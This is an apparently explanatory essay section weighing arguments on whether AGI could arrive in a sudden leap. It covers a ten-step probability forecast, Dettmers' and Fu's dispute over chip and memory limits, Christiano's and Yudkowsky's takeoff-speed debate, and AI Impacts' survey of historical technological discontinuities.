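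*10 quick takes about AGI* argues more broadly that complexity theory sets no practical bounds on AI because its results mainly describe how fully general, deterministic methods behave as problems grow arbitrarily large. Part of this objection doesn't apply to the theorem, which also covers methods that make random choices. But the theorem describes only how the required computation grows, not how much is needed to handle situations as complex as the ones people face. Even exponential growth can be manageable over a limited range. For n = 1,000, 2ⁿ is about 10^301, but 1.01ⁿ is only about 21,000.

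The cases Hirahara used are also peculiar. A standard method for solving simultaneous equations easily finds a rule that fits all the examples, and the hard part is deciding whether a shorter program would do the same job. In those cases Ingenia's difficulty comes from the limit on program length, and enough extra memory would remove it. Ciphers would remain hard to learn with any amount of memory, so extra memory doesn't make learning easy in general. But developers can choose to train models with billions more parameters, so a tight limit on length describes their situation poorly.

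*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), a later paper, adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language, so if producing such creatures is intractable, either the usual belief about hard problems is false or something exponentially unlikely happened here. A third possibility, that the problem is hard in general but was manageable in the one case that mattered, fits Guerzhoy's earlier reply better than the other two. In any case, evolution's success offers engineers little reassurance, given Cotra's estimate of how much computation it took.

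If somebody did repair the proof, it would rule out a gradual approach to human-like AI through learning from examples as firmly as it ruled out a jump, so it would give no reason to expect one more than the other. It would also leave other routes open. Brain emulation starts from a scan instead of examples of behaviour, and reinforcement learning supplies rewards, which Ingenia's examples do not contain. AGI has to match what people can do, but it does not have to do it in a human-like way.

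### Ten requirements for transformative AGI by 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is a forecast, not an attempted proof. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote it for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Both consider AGI likely in the long run, and Sanders was working at OpenAI at the time.

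Their target, transformative AGI, is much harder to reach than AGI in the usual sense. It must be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at roughly human cost or less. They set the limit at $25 an hour, which has to cover computing, a share of the training cost and a robot body where the job needs one. They then list ten requirements and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are met. The last column gives the running product of these estimates.

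| Requirement by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI systems can learn jobs faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 per human-equivalent hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
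| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The five technical requirements alone reduce the chance to about 1%, and the other five reduce it by a little more than half again.

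AI would need to learn faster than people do, because people take twenty or thirty years to learn a complex job by trial and error. An AI system that learned at the same pace would miss the 2043 deadline even if researchers found the right algorithm soon. A faster computer wouldn't shorten trials that take time in the physical world, such as waiting for a soufflé to bake before improving the recipe. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest that realistic simulations, huge collections of recordings of people at work, and many robots sharing what they learn could get round the problem, but they think it more likely than not that these won't arrive in time.

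The authors give their lowest probability, 16%, to the cost of running AGI falling far enough. They estimate that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second and that an AI doing the same amount of computation on 2023 hardware would cost about $1 million an hour, which is 40,000 times too much. They expect hardware to improve by at most a factor of about 100 in fifteen years, which would still leave the price at $10,000 an hour. To close the remaining gap, AGI would have to need much less computation than a brain. They consider this possible, and give an 80% chance that the requirement lies within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's in either direction. They get 16% by combining that range with their hardware forecast.

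### How a long chain can mislead

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". If every requirement had an 80% chance, the product would be 11%. For the product to reach 50%, the ten probabilities would have to average about 93%.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one assumes that all the earlier requirements hold. In practice that is hard to imagine, and people tend to give something closer to the probability of each step on its own. The product is then too low when the same causes help several steps succeed.

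Take three steps that each have a 50% chance. Simple multiplication gives 12.5%. Now suppose that there are two equally likely futures. In one, AI research goes well and each step has a 90% chance. In the other, it goes badly and each has a 10% chance. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all three succeed is

½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ = 36.5%

which is nearly three times as high. If the first step succeeds, the research is probably going well, so the chance of the second rises to 82%. If both succeed, the third has a chance of 89%. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% gives the same 36.5%.

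Multiplying the probabilities in a chain of steps also gives too low an answer if the goal can be reached another way. Suppose that whenever the three steps don't all succeed, there is a 20% chance that some other method works. That adds a fifth of the remaining 63.5%, raising the total to about 49%. The original answer was too low by a factor of four, even though the estimate for each step was right on its own.

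Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated both objections. They say they described the requirements broadly enough to cover many possible designs, and that assuming AGI is on its way made their figures for chip production and hardware much higher. The same assumption lowers some of their other figures, because a country that saw a rival about to build AGI might start a war. Correlation can therefore raise or lower the total.

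This answers part of the objection but is less convincing for the software steps. If researchers had already found the algorithms for AGI, AI systems would probably be very useful for finding faster ways to train it, yet the authors give that step only 40% and base their argument mainly on how people learn. They also warn that showing a technology won't arrive requires ruling out every possible design, including those nobody has thought of, and this warning applies to their own list. Their total is probably too low, though nobody can say by how much without redoing the estimates.

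### The assumptions in late 2026

For the first requirement, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders relied on four tasks that AI had found surprisingly hard: walking, driving, reading medical scans and simulating a nematode worm. They reasoned that if AI struggled with tasks that insects or ordinary workers could manage, AGI must be much further off. Since then, driverless taxis have begun carrying paying passengers in several American cities, although hospitals still employ radiologists. The largest gains have been in other areas. AI systems now carry out long programming tasks with little supervision, and one has produced the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations that Genewein and colleagues describe. Slow progress on walking was a poor guide to progress in mathematics. The 60% estimate now looks too low for cognitive work but more defensible for physical work.

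Models now learn faster at jobs whose results a computer can check in seconds, because they can practise on many such tasks at once. Learning is still slow for work whose results take weeks to appear or depend on another person's judgement.

The $1 million figure has held up worst as a guide to what useful AI costs. In 2025 OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens for GPT-5's output, so a model that writes 100 tokens a second would cost $3.60 an hour. This shows that a system can do a good deal of skilled work with far less computation than the authors attributed to a brain. It does not prove that AGI will be cheap, because GPT-5 was not AGI and systems that keep rereading long documents cost more.

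Their hardware forecast has been more accurate. A 100-fold increase in fifteen years is a factor of about 1.36 a year, not far below the 1.5 a year that Genewein and colleagues estimate for computing power per dollar. They therefore disagree with more optimistic forecasters mostly about software.

If the first three estimates rise from 60%, 40% and 16% to 90%, 80% and 60%, the final answer becomes 4.5%, about eleven times the original. Even if all three were certain, it would be only 10.4%, because the estimates for robots, chip production and possible derailments would still lower it. So someone who accepts those other estimates can be very impressed by recent AI and still doubt that it will do nearly all physical and mental work by 2043.

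### Late arrival and sudden arrival

Transformative AGI could be unlikely by 2043 and still arrive suddenly later. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think it is rather likely by 2100, and their calculation does not cover how large the last step would be.

The paper's definition also excludes some of the jumps that worry people most. A system that outperformed every expert but cost $1 million an hour would fail the $25 test, yet a company could run it for a thousand hours, or about six weeks, for $1 billion. That might be enough to solve important scientific problems or design a better system. The paper explicitly allows for expensive AGI of this kind before 2043, so its 0.4% is not an estimate of the chance of a sudden jump in capability.

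The list is more useful for working out what a jump would require. If spare chips, power and robots were already available, a new algorithm could have large effects very quickly. If the algorithm came first, its effects would spread only as fast as companies could build the chips, power supply and robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected enough hardware to exist only shortly before 2043, which would make the slower course more likely. But if AGI needs far less computation than a brain, the hardware may already exist.

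## The argument that hardware limits rule out a leap

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected chips to keep improving, but too slowly to make AGI cheap by 2043. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks chips have almost no room left to improve. His essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) argues that people who predict AGI treat computation as an abstract idea when it is a physical process. Dettmers knows the hardware well, having spent years finding ways to run large models on few chips. He also considers AI useful. He thinks AI agents should write more than 90% of all code and text, and an AI model wrote most of the essay, largely from his dictation.

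### Dettmers's case

A chip has to fetch data from memory and then combine it. Smaller transistors make the combining much more efficient. They help less with the fetching because, by Dettmers's account, the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance it travels. Chips contain several small stores of data called caches, all built with the same technology, and the larger ones are slower because they are further from the units that do the arithmetic. Memory now takes up almost all the area of a chip. Dettmers writes that a manufacturer could easily build a chip that performs 10^19 operations a second, but could not supply it with data fast enough for those operations to be useful.

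Dettmers applies the same reasoning to the transformer. One part of each layer combines the information held at each word, and another part, called attention, fetches information from other words. He thinks these are close to the simplest possible ways of doing both, so a new design could improve on them only slightly.

The other half of the argument is that steady progress needs exponentially growing resources. Physicists once made great discoveries alone, but particle colliders now cost billions and mostly rule out theories. Ideas within a field also overlap, so each new one adds less. Dettmers says AI developers escaped this problem for years because chips also improved exponentially, so steady gains cost a roughly constant amount of money.

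Dettmers argues that chips' performance per cost peaked around 2018. Since then chipmakers have added features that each give a one-time gain, such as special units for multiplying matrices, faster memory, and arithmetic on shorter numbers. He expects the last large gains, from better connections between chips in the same rack, to run out in 2026 or 2027, leaving one or perhaps two more years of scaling. An AI system that tried to improve itself would face the same rising costs, so he expects it to fill gaps in what AI can do without setting off a runaway process.

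Dettmers's definition of AGI includes physical work, and part of his pessimism comes from the cost of collecting data for robots. But his argument about chips would apply equally to a purely cognitive AGI.

### Why memory limits the speed of writing

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. In the simplest kind of model, the chip must read every parameter from memory to produce each token. Take a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each, or 70 gigabytes, on a chip that reads 3.35 terabytes and performs 10^15 operations a second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has roughly these figures. The chip can read the whole model

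3,350 / 70 ≈ 48

times a second, so it can write at most about 48 tokens a second for one user. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which comes to 1.4 × 10^11 operations. The arithmetic alone would therefore allow about 7,000 tokens a second. More than 99% of it stands idle, and a chip with ten times as many arithmetic units would write no faster.

Engineers broadly accept this part of the argument. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the speed at which a model writes is limited by how fast the chip can read memory, not by its peak arithmetic speed. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips, measured on 64-bit numbers, rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory speed rose only 17-fold. The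 fast memory that AI chips use also became about 35% more expensive per gigabyte between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary memory became cheaper. Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid the problem by putting all the memory on the chip, but language models soon became too large to fit.

### How serving many users recovers the loss

The chip has to read the parameters once for each step of writing, however many users it is serving. If it writes the next token for 150 users in each step, each user still gets about 48 tokens a second, but the total is about 7,000 and nearly all of the chip's arithmetic capacity is in use. Tom's Hardware gives the same explanation in its description of a benchmark of AI servers, saying that a chip produces the most when it serves many clients together. The memory limit affects training and the reading of a user's prompt much less, because the chip can process many tokens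 at once.

Batching works less well when conversations are long. To write each new token, the model uses stored results for every earlier token in the conversation, and users can't share these. In Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, these results take up about 0.16 megabytes per token at one byte per number. Suppose eight H100s, with 640 gigabytes of memory in total, serve 500 users with conversations of 4,000 tokens each. At every step, the chips read 70 gigabytes of parameters and about 330 gigabytes of stored results. Even if passing data between chips took no time, they could use only about 59% of their arithmetic capacity. With conversations of 32,000 tokens, the memory would hold results for only 108 users, and the chips could use only about 8% of their capacity.

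Many recent models make this harder by dividing each layer into "experts" and sending each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, uses 8 of its 256 experts for each token. Each expert therefore processes about one token in 32, and the operator needs about 32 times as many users to keep the arithmetic units equally busy. Dettmers points out that this favours companies with very many customers, though he thinks better software could remove their advantage.

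The memory limit mostly determines how fast a single copy of a model can generate text and how much it costs to run. It does not limit what a model can learn to do.

### Whether chips stopped improving in 2018

Shorter numbers are the clearest example of Dettmers's one-off features. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number only 16. Each halving of the number's length roughly doubles the speed at which a chip can do arithmetic and halves the memory a model needs. At 4 bits, the example model shrinks to 35 gigabytes and one user gets 96 tokens a second. But there is little room to go below 4 bits, because a 2-bit number can take only four values.

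Epoch AI adjusts for this by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores no higher. By that measure, performance per dollar still grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, gives about 3.7 times as much performance per dollar as its A100 from 2020. The claim that performance per cost peaked in 2018 is therefore wrong for arithmetic performance.

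It is less wrong about how much useful work chips do, since Epoch AI relied on the manufacturers' peak figures, which leave out memory speed. Progress also came in spurts, with price-performance nearly flat until mid-2024 and then about doubling in a year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. Someone who looked only at early 2024 could reasonably have thought that progress was ending.

Memory is also still improving. Based on Ma and Patterson's figures, Nvidia's 2026 generation can read up to about 16 terabytes a second, nearly five times as much as the H100. At that speed, the example model could write more than 230 tokens a second for one user. Ma and Patterson also see room for new kinds of memory. Stacks of flash, the storage used in phones, could hold about ten times as much as today's fast memory and be read about as quickly. Flash is slow to write and eventually wears out,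 but that matters little for parameters, which don't change while a model is in use. Dettmers accepts that memory could improve but considers the gain minor.

### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who works on the low-level programs that run AI chips, answered within a week in an essay called *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. According to a summary by Together AI, where Fu is a vice president (*Research POV*, 2025), he accepts that the physical constraints are real but argues that current systems are far from reaching them. Leading training runs use only about 20% of the arithmetic available, and running a finished model often uses less than 10%. Training with 4-bit numbers would make more arithmetic available. Fu also calls models a "lagging indicator" because the ones people could use in 2025 had been trained on older chips.

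Meta's announcement of its Llama 4 Behemoth model supports the 20% figure. Nesov, who often writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, quotes Meta as saying that it trained the model with 8-bit numbers on 32,000 chips and got 390 trillion operations a second from each. That is about 20% of an H100's peak for 8-bit numbers, but nearly 40% of its peak for 16-bit numbers. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the theoretical peak, but the chips still have to exchange data and do some steps more precisely. Part of the unused capacity that Fu describes is therefore the idle arithmetic capacity that Dettmers considers useless.

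The headroom he describes is also finite. If training went from using 20% of the hardware's capacity to 100%, and 4-bit arithmetic then doubled the speed, the gain would be tenfold, but no one reaches 100%. Going from 20% to 40% and switching to 4-bit arithmetic would give a fourfold gain. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a fourfold gain equals less than a year of growth at that pace.

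Fu's point about the lag is stronger. Judging by Epoch AI's sales figures, buyers acquired computing power equal to about 22 million H100s from 2023 through 2025, about 70% of it in 2025. Most of it was too new to have trained the models that disappointed Dettmers.

### What scaling has depended on

If training compute grew fivefold a year and chips gave 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, the remaining factor of more than three came mainly from companies spending more. Better chips account for only about a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Dettmers is therefore mistaken that cheap chips were what made scaling affordable in recent years, and scaling would not stop just because chips stopped improving.

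Scaling therefore also has a financial limit. If the cost of a training run rises by a factor of 3.4 a year, a run that costs $1 billion today will cost almost $40 billion in three years. Nesov expects that once a single training system costs about $100 billion, it will be able to grow only about as fast as chips improve, unless AI agents become reliable. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs. It warns that compute could grow more slowly after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, although developers could respond by using more chips.

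Dettmers has good reason to expect a slowdown within a few years, because companies will run short of money they are willing to risk. That is a financial limit, though he describes further scaling as physically infeasible. A company with good evidence that the next training run would produce AGI might be willing to pay much more.

### How long it takes to add hardware

A company that suddenly wants more computing power needs chips, a building and electricity, and it cannot expand until the slowest of these is ready. The building can be the quickest: in 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI put 100,000 chips into a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee, in about four months, although a new site usually takes a year or more. The successor to that data centre, Colossus 2, is now the largest AI data centre in the world, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). By the same estimate, Huawei's data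 centre in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Huawei's own chips, has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

Even when a factory has room for an order, making a chip takes three or four months, and packaging and testing add more time. Building a new factory takes years. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024. Memory factories are no faster to build. Micron, one of the three main suppliers of fast memory, broke ground on a factory in Idaho in 2022 and planned to produce the first chips there in 2027. Such delays affected buyers in 2026. Ma and Patterson report that prices for every kind of memory and storage surged that year because of unexpected demand.

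Electricity can take the longest to secure. In the United States, the developer of a typical power plant completed in 2023 had requested a grid connection about five years earlier. Companies can avoid this wait by generating their own power from gas, as xAI did in Memphis, but by the end of 2025 manufacturers of large gas turbines had sold most of their production for the next few years.

A leap that needed ten times the world's present stock of chips would therefore take years, however good the idea behind it. Computing power can still grow fast, because many factories and power plants are already under construction. Buyers acquired about two and a half times as much AI computing power in 2025 as in 2023 and 2024 combined.

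### The forecasts and what happened

Dettmers had made a similar prediction in 2020, writing as tim_dettmers on LessWrong. He argued that AGI was physically impossible on classical computers, because nobody can build structures smaller than atoms, remove unlimited heat from a chip or send signals faster than light. He expected computers to reach these limits "within a couple of years". He wrote that two more orders of magnitude of capability were realistic and that anything beyond that was wishful thinking. But he thought quantum computers might make AGI possible around 2035 to 2037. His definition of AGI was also demanding, since it allowed no silly mistakes.

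Dettmers doesn't specify in his forecast what the two orders of magnitude measure. If he meant training compute, the forecast has failed. According to Epoch AI, GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 in 2025, an increase of more than three orders of magnitude. Unofficial estimates for the largest runs of 2026 exceed 10^27. If he meant single chips, the forecast has held so far, because they have improved by little more than a factor of ten since 2020 when compared at the same numerical precision. Most of the growth in training compute came from connecting more chips and running them for longer. Dettmers had expected this to fail, since at the time doubling the number of chips sometimes doubled the training time. Engineers found ways round that problem faster than he expected.

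He had some reason for pessimism at the end of 2025. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that GPT-4.5 disappointed many people early that year. Each earlier GPT model had used about a hundred times the compute of the last, but GPT-5 broke that pattern. Following it would have taken 10^27 FLOP, which OpenAI didn't attempt, so 2025 didn't show what the largest expected increase in scale would have achieved.

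Dettmers wrote that there might be no more meaningful improvements. This forecast proved wrong within a year, when AI produced the Navier–Stokes proof. His forecast that scaling has one or two years left runs until the end of 2027. It could still come true, since Epoch AI considers a slowdown possible in the same period.

Fu's claims have held up better, though not on every point. Models kept improving as newer chips came into use. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model with 4-bit numbers for the experts and 8-bit numbers for attention. The 4-bit version wouldn't run at first on one of AMD's newest chips because the software wasn't ready. Epoch AI found that earlier number formats took three or four years to spread widely. Chips for 4-bit training went on sale in late 2024, so at that pace it would become standard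 around 2028. It is unclear whether Fu's 20% figure has risen, because developers publish too little about how much of their chips' computing capacity they use.

Dettmers and Fu disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. In their January 2026 debate on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?*, both expected AI agents to become very useful, and Fu said that agents could already help write the low-level programs he specialises in. Epoch AI has since adopted a measure for comparing chips that includes memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic, as Dettmers would recommend.

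### A jump in software on existing chips

Even if Dettmers is right and no chip ever improves again, the chips people have already bought would keep working. A hundred thousand H100s at 40% utilization perform about 4 × 10^19 operations a second, enough to repeat a training run of Grok 4's size in about 145 days. A method that needed a hundredth of that compute would finish in a day and a half on the same chips, so they could be a hardware overhang.

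Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* treats software, chip technology and chip production as separate sources of progress, each with its own limit. Dettmers's argument about memory and number formats applies to chip technology, and the argument about lead times applies to chip production. His only arguments against a jump in software are his claims that ideas overlap and that the transformer is nearly optimal.

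The argument is much weaker when applied to software. A design can be nearly optimal at moving data through a chip and still learn very inefficiently. Today's models train on more than ten trillion tokens, while a person has probably heard and read well under a billion words by age twenty. Dettmers himself warns the leading laboratories that their hardware could become a liability if research proves to matter more than scale. His warning would make little sense if no large gains in software were left.

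Dettmers's own work includes a small example of a score rising quickly on unchanged hardware. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters that solved almost none of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The model kept getting the names of functions slightly wrong. Dettmers added a program that matched each wrong name to the nearest real one, and the score rose to 7%. Making sure that the model's commands ended properly raised it to 14%, and similar small changes raised it to 24%, about level with OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o at the time. The model already had most of the ability it needed, and a few simple fixes let it use that ability. This is not a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard, because the model only caught up with what others could do.

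Hardware could still hold back a new method that doesn't suit existing chips. AI chips are designed for large matrix multiplications in which many tokens share each reading of the parameters. A method that learned continually from each user, for example, might need a separate set of parameters for each one, so tokens from different users could no longer share a reading. In the earlier example, losing that sharing cuts the speed from 7,000 tokens a second to 48. A method that needed a hundredth of the arithmetic but lost this sharing could therefore be slower than the one it replaced, at least until someone built chips to suit it.

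## The argument from economics and history that progress is continuous

A better method could run on chips that people already own, so a shortage of new chips can't rule out a sudden jump. Another argument for gradual progress doesn't depend on physical limits. If an extremely powerful AI system would be very valuable, a slightly weaker one would be nearly as valuable, so somebody will probably build the weaker one first.

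### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of language models on human feedback, set out the best-known version of this argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Three years later he argued about it in a long online chat with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI who expects a sudden jump.

Christiano assumes that engineers who can build an extremely capable system could have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, perhaps with a smaller network or less training. He also assumes that the slightly worse system would be only slightly less useful, so it would bring almost as much economic growth and military power.

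Suppose a company could raise enough money to train an AGI capable of taking over the world. Christiano reasons that six months earlier, it would have been worthwhile for someone to spend half as much on a system that could merely transform the world, and to collect six months of enormous profits. The same reasoning applies to each earlier system. The extremely powerful system should therefore arrive in a world that weaker systems have already changed a great deal.

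The first premise is weakest where few people have been trying. Christiano accepts that neglected problems are easier to improve on quickly, and he explains AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, this way. Individual programmers had written many of the earlier Go programs, and then a large laboratory took up the problem. Even so, he estimates that the jump was worth only a few years of progress. He expects companies to have spent trillions of dollars on AI research by the time AGI is near, which would leave few easy gains. He says his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. He also thinks a jump is very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day change their minds.

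Yudkowsky mainly disputes the premise about usefulness. He points out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also expects regulation to limit the economic effect of weaker systems. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if testing and approval still take years. The objection about regulation is stronger against Christiano's forecast of economic growth than against his forecast of capability, because people could still build and study the weaker systems even if the economy hardly grew. But regulation could also reduce the profits that are supposed to pay for those systems.

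Two of Christiano's predictions from the chat are a small test of how well competition works. He expected Nvidia to lose its very large profit margin as rivals caught up. Instead it became the world's most valuable company, and in its 2025 financial year it kept more than half of its revenue as profit. Competitors had a huge incentive to close the gap but did not do so in four years, though Nvidia had built its lead over many generations of chips. Christiano also guessed that income from AI coding assistants would start below $10 million a year and double annually, which would have made it at most $160 million by 2025. Late that year, Anthropic announced that its coding assistant alone was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. Christiano was right that weak assistants would come first and improve gradually, but he badly underestimated the speed.

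### Why continuous progress could still be very fast

Christiano's "slow takeoff" forecast is misleadingly named, because the growth he predicts is fast. He means that world economic output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten, which is just under 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years takes 19% a year, faster than any large country has sustained. AI Impacts notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom reserved "slow" for a transition lasting decades or centuries. Christiano also expects AI to transform the world earlier than people who predict a jump do, because he thinks the weaker systems will matter too.

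The speed comes from AI helping to improve AI. If AI doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research, Christiano suggests, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three months. He sees no reason for a leap when AI overtakes human researchers. If AI's contribution grows steadily, research will be going about twice as fast as people could manage alone when that contribution equals theirs.

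Smooth progress in AI can nevertheless fail Christiano's own test. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* includes a simple model in which AI output is added to human output. Set human output at 1 and let AI output triple every year. Total output in successive years might then be

1.01, 1.04, 1.11, 1.33, 2, 4

The economy doubles in the last year and nearly doubles over the four years before that. Ordinary economic growth would make up the difference, so this narrowly counts as a slow takeoff. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the economy will double within a year once AI output reaches an eighth of human output, because the total then goes from 1.125 to 2.25 times human output. AI has added only about 12% over the previous four years, so this counts as a fast takeoff, even though AI output has followed a smooth curve throughout.

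Christiano, the best-known defender of continuity, once put the chance that the economy will double in one year without first doubling over four years at about 30%. A comment in the same discussion, apparently also his, raises it to between 40% and 50%. He is therefore far from sure that there will be much economic warning.

### Many small pieces of knowledge

The economist Robin Hanson argued against a jump in a long debate with Yudkowsky in 2008, ten years before Christiano's essay. He argued that capable minds, companies and economies depend on a huge stock of specific knowledge, and that almost all innovations add only a little to it. A small team with one brilliant insight would still lack nearly everything else that the rest of the world knew.

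The size of any jump depends heavily on how many improvements make up the total gain. Suppose that AI becomes a thousand times more efficient, in a field where efficiency normally grows tenfold a year. If a hundred equal improvements produced the gain, each one multiplied efficiency by about 1.07, which is eleven days of normal progress. If only three equal improvements produced it, each one multiplied efficiency by ten, which is a year of normal progress.

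Hanson has looked for signs that AI depends on unusually large insights and found none. If AI depended on such insights, a few papers should receive an exceptional share of its citations, but citations are about equally concentrated in many sciences. This is fairly weak evidence, because citations show which papers researchers found worth mentioning, not how much those papers improved AI systems.

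The development of language models partly supports both sides of the 2008 debate. Hanson had defended Cyc, a project that had employed people since 1984 to enter common-sense facts into a database by hand. He was right that a capable system would need an enormous number of specific facts, but no one had to enter them, because a single training method could absorb them from text. The need for so many facts therefore doesn't guarantee that progress will come in small steps, if one method can absorb them all at once. In practice, though, developers needed years of increasingly large training runs to get there.

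Yann LeCun reached a similar conclusion for engineering reasons. On Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024, he said that AGI would not arrive in a single event, with someone discovering a secret and switching on a machine. He said researchers still had to develop systems that learn how the world works from video, remember large amounts, reason, and plan at several levels of detail. He expected that getting all of this to work together would take at least ten years and probably much longer.

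Even if several parts are still missing, AI capability could jump at the end, because a machine might be useless until every part works. LeCun's view requires partial systems to be useful in the meantime, and some are, such as the world model that lets a robot arm pick up unfamiliar objects.

In 2025 LeCun said that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI, left Meta, and started a company called Advanced Machine Intelligence to develop world models. That December he also argued that general intelligence does not exist, because human abilities are specialised too. If so, there is no single threshold for a machine to cross. But his criticism of language models makes his forecast of gradual progress harder to defend, because if the whole industry has bought its chips for the wrong method, it could switch them to the right one fairly quickly. His forecast then depends on the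 new method needing many years of engineering.

### The record of past technologies

If economics usually keeps progress smooth, large jumps should be rare in the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) tests this. To find technologies that might have jumped, the researchers asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty for good examples, and searched for images of graphs with abrupt changes. They gathered about ninety suggestions, then looked for historical data on measures that people might care about, such as how much cotton one worker could clean in a day. They excluded measures that were bound to jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

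They finished studying 38 trends and measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled. Twenty trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and fifteen had one of more than a hundred. Many of these jumps occurred in sparse or noisy records, where nobody could have confidently predicted the next point. If only clear departures from a trend count, twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had a jump of more than a hundred years, and ten events produced all of those jumps.

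| Event | Measure | Change | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | 13 to 62.5 metres | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Time for a short message to cross | Over a week to hours | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Largest ship | About five times the weight | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Time for a short message to cross | Hours to minutes | 1,335 |
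| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude reached | About 1 to 25 miles | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | About four times faster | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 564 to 1,067 metres | Over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | Over 2,000 times more | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 290 to 10,000 knots | About 500 |
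| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | About 30 to over 90 kelvin | 140 |

Several of these are oddities. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) suggests that the designer of the *Great Eastern* built the ship mainly because he thought it was a good idea. Its owners never filled its holds, and it ran at a loss for years. The German army apparently wanted the Paris Gun to frighten people, since it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. In both cases, somebody was willing to pay for an extreme value of one feature and sacrifice everything else.

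The figures for the whole survey fit this pattern. Sixteen trends measured a feature of a product, such as its size, and had an average of 4.6 jumps of more than ten years each. The six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its main job had only two jumps in total, both shorter than a century. Christiano's argument predicts this difference, because people work hardest on what they most want, but six trends is a very small sample.

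Other jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, when the Wright brothers' first one flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the fastest liners. But they couldn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly some 1,600 miles without landing. That happened in 1919, and the record jumped to reflect sixteen years of improvement in speed. Similarly, an unpowered missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do so was certain to break the record by a huge margin. Grace notes that someone who had followed the separate trend for rockets could have predicted this.

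Progress was smooth in many cases that people remember as revolutions. AI Impacts found no jump equal to even ten years of progress in American deaths from syphilis when penicillin arrived, in the energy of particle accelerators, or in the capacity of transatlantic cables. It also found none in the survey's two AI trends, chess and image recognition.

Faster progress often followed a jump. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and after 1987 it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that still needs checking. If it holds, people who have just seen AI capability jump should expect more fast progress rather than a pause.

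### Nuclear weapons

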